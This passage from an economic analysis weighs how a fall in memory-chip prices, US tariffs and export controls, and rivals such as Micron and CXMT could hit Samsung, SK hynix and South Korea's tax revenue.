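| Tax lost in a year | – | 98 | 131 |

Profits fall much faster than prices because the factories cost nearly as much to run when chips are cheap. If shipments also fell by a fifth, the two companies together would earn only about 10 trillion won a quarter in the worse case. They would still avoid the losses of 2023 because prices in 2026 are far above costs. Minimum prices in their long-term contracts would help if customers honored them. A weaker won, which often accompanies bad news for Korean exports, would also help by making each dollar of sales worth more in won.

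The government would have a harder time than the companies. Corporate tax revenue fell 24.6 trillion won short of the budget in 2023 and 15.2 trillion short in 2024. If memory prices halved from their 2026 level, the government could lose about four times as much as it did in 2023, because it now expects so much more tax from the two companies. The loss would come in stages, because large companies pay part of each year's tax in August and September, based on first-half results, and the rest the following spring. If prices collapsed in January 2028, the government would first lose revenue that August, eight months into a budget it had written during the boom.

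If prices halved, cancelling all 21.3 trillion won of public AI spending on chips, data centres and robots would cover less than a quarter of the gap. Cutting it would therefore help little, but the government may do so anyway, because research has fewer defenders than pensions or child allowances. Yoon's government cut state research spending by about 15% in its 2024 budget, drawn up during the record tax shortfall of 2023. Officials cited wasteful spending as the reason, so the shortfall was at most part of the cause.

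The Future Fund's reserve could prevent a repeat. It will hold about 140 trillion won if the government saves all the extra money that reached the fund in December, except the 4.1 trillion won it is using for last-minute additions to the budget. That would pay for three more years of the fund's projects at the 2027 level. But if prices halved, the reserve would replace only about 17 months of lost tax revenue, and other ministries would want the money too.

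Analysts disagree about how likely such a slump is. Several brokers raised their forecasts for SK hynix after its October results, and some expect it to earn more than 100 trillion won in the fourth quarter. BNK Securities stayed neutral, citing slower growth in memory demand and the risk that high interest rates will leave AI companies unable to pay their debts. Investors had sold memory shares earlier in the autumn over doubts about the returns on AI investment, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 3분기 영업익 180조 넘나…메모리 호황에 실적 질주*.

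### American tariffs and export controls

The two companies are also exposed to US tariffs. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the US government said it intended to give Korea terms on any chip tariffs no less favourable than those in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade as Korea's. Only Taiwan trades chips on that scale. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors, exempting those used in American data centres, and left open a broader tariff later.

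Taiwan's agreement, also from January, shows what "no less favourable" might mean. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. These terms suit TSMC, which makes processors in both Taiwan and the United States, better than they would suit Korea's chipmakers. Samsung's Texas factory makes processors and SK hynix plans to package memory in Indiana, but both companies make their DRAM in Asia. The same terms could therefore exempt little or no Korean memory from the tariff.

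Who would pay a tariff depends on how scarce memory is. Suppose the United States taxed imported memory at 25% and a gigabyte sold for $10. During a shortage, an American buyer would pay $12.50 because it could not find the memory elsewhere. In a glut, the buyer could turn to a rival with American factories, and SK hynix would have to cut its price to $8 so that its memory, with the tariff, cost the same $10 as the rival's. HBM would often avoid the tariff at first, since much of it goes to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to the processor. To tax that HBM, the United States would have to tax the finished accelerators or servers.

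American rules also limit what the companies can do in China. Samsung makes flash in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. Both used to have open-ended permission to send American chipmaking equipment to these plants. The US government ended that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual approvals, starting with 2026. A memory factory needs new machines every few years to keep its costs competitive, so one refused renewal could leave a plant behind its rivals. The companies must therefore plan decade-long investments without knowing whether they can ship equipment after the current year.

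Washington has a reason to keep renewing them, because losing the Chinese plants' output would make memory even more expensive for American buyers. It has been stricter about HBM. In December 2024 it restricted HBM exports to China, including stacks made in Korea. This rule makes Korea more dependent on the United States, since it largely closes the only other market with a large AI industry.

### Micron and the Chinese and Taiwanese makers

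Micron stands to gain if American buyers or officials want a supplier closer to home. For now it is growing more slowly than its Korean rivals. TrendForce estimates that Micron's DRAM revenue rose by 10% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 19% at Samsung and 43% at SK hynix. Micron will become a greater threat to them once it has new American factories and memory is plentiful enough for buyers to choose between suppliers.

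The shortage has also revived smaller companies. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have moved much of their production to advanced memory, and Taiwanese makers have taken up the older kinds. DRAM revenue at Nanya, the largest of them, grew by 60% in the quarter to $4.2 billion, still less than a tenth of SK hynix's.

China's CXMT is the more serious long-term competitor. Phone and PC makers that can no longer afford Korean memory have a strong reason to try CXMT's, and CXMT can use the income to expand. Restrictions on sales of American equipment slow its progress towards HBM, which benefits Korea, but some of the same policy makes the future of Korean companies' plants in China uncertain. If CXMT took much of the market for ordinary DRAM, Samsung and SK hynix would lose the business they fall back on when HBM sells badly, and would depend even more on American AI companies.

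### Whether scarcity protects Korea

Strong demand makes some of these risks look smaller. Customers still want far more HBM than they can get, and TrendForce found that North American cloud companies were ordering extra server memory even after negotiating long-term contracts. American data centres would therefore bear most of the cost of a tariff on Korean memory, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would presumably lobby against it. Korea's negotiators can fairly argue that the US depends on this trade as much as Korea does.

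The two companies can also limit a glut by delaying the machines for their new factories. Three companies make almost all the world's HBM, so prices would change noticeably if these two held back. But a company that held back alone would lose sales to the others, and competition law forbids them from agreeing to do it together.

While the boom lasts, the shortage of memory chips protects Korea well against tariffs and demands for lower prices, but a fall in AI spending would end the shortage. American buyers could then push prices down, Korean sellers would bear the cost of any tariff, and the government would be negotiating with Washington just as its tax revenue was shrinking. Korea would do better to seek firm terms on tariffs and on its companies' plants in China while memory is still scarce.
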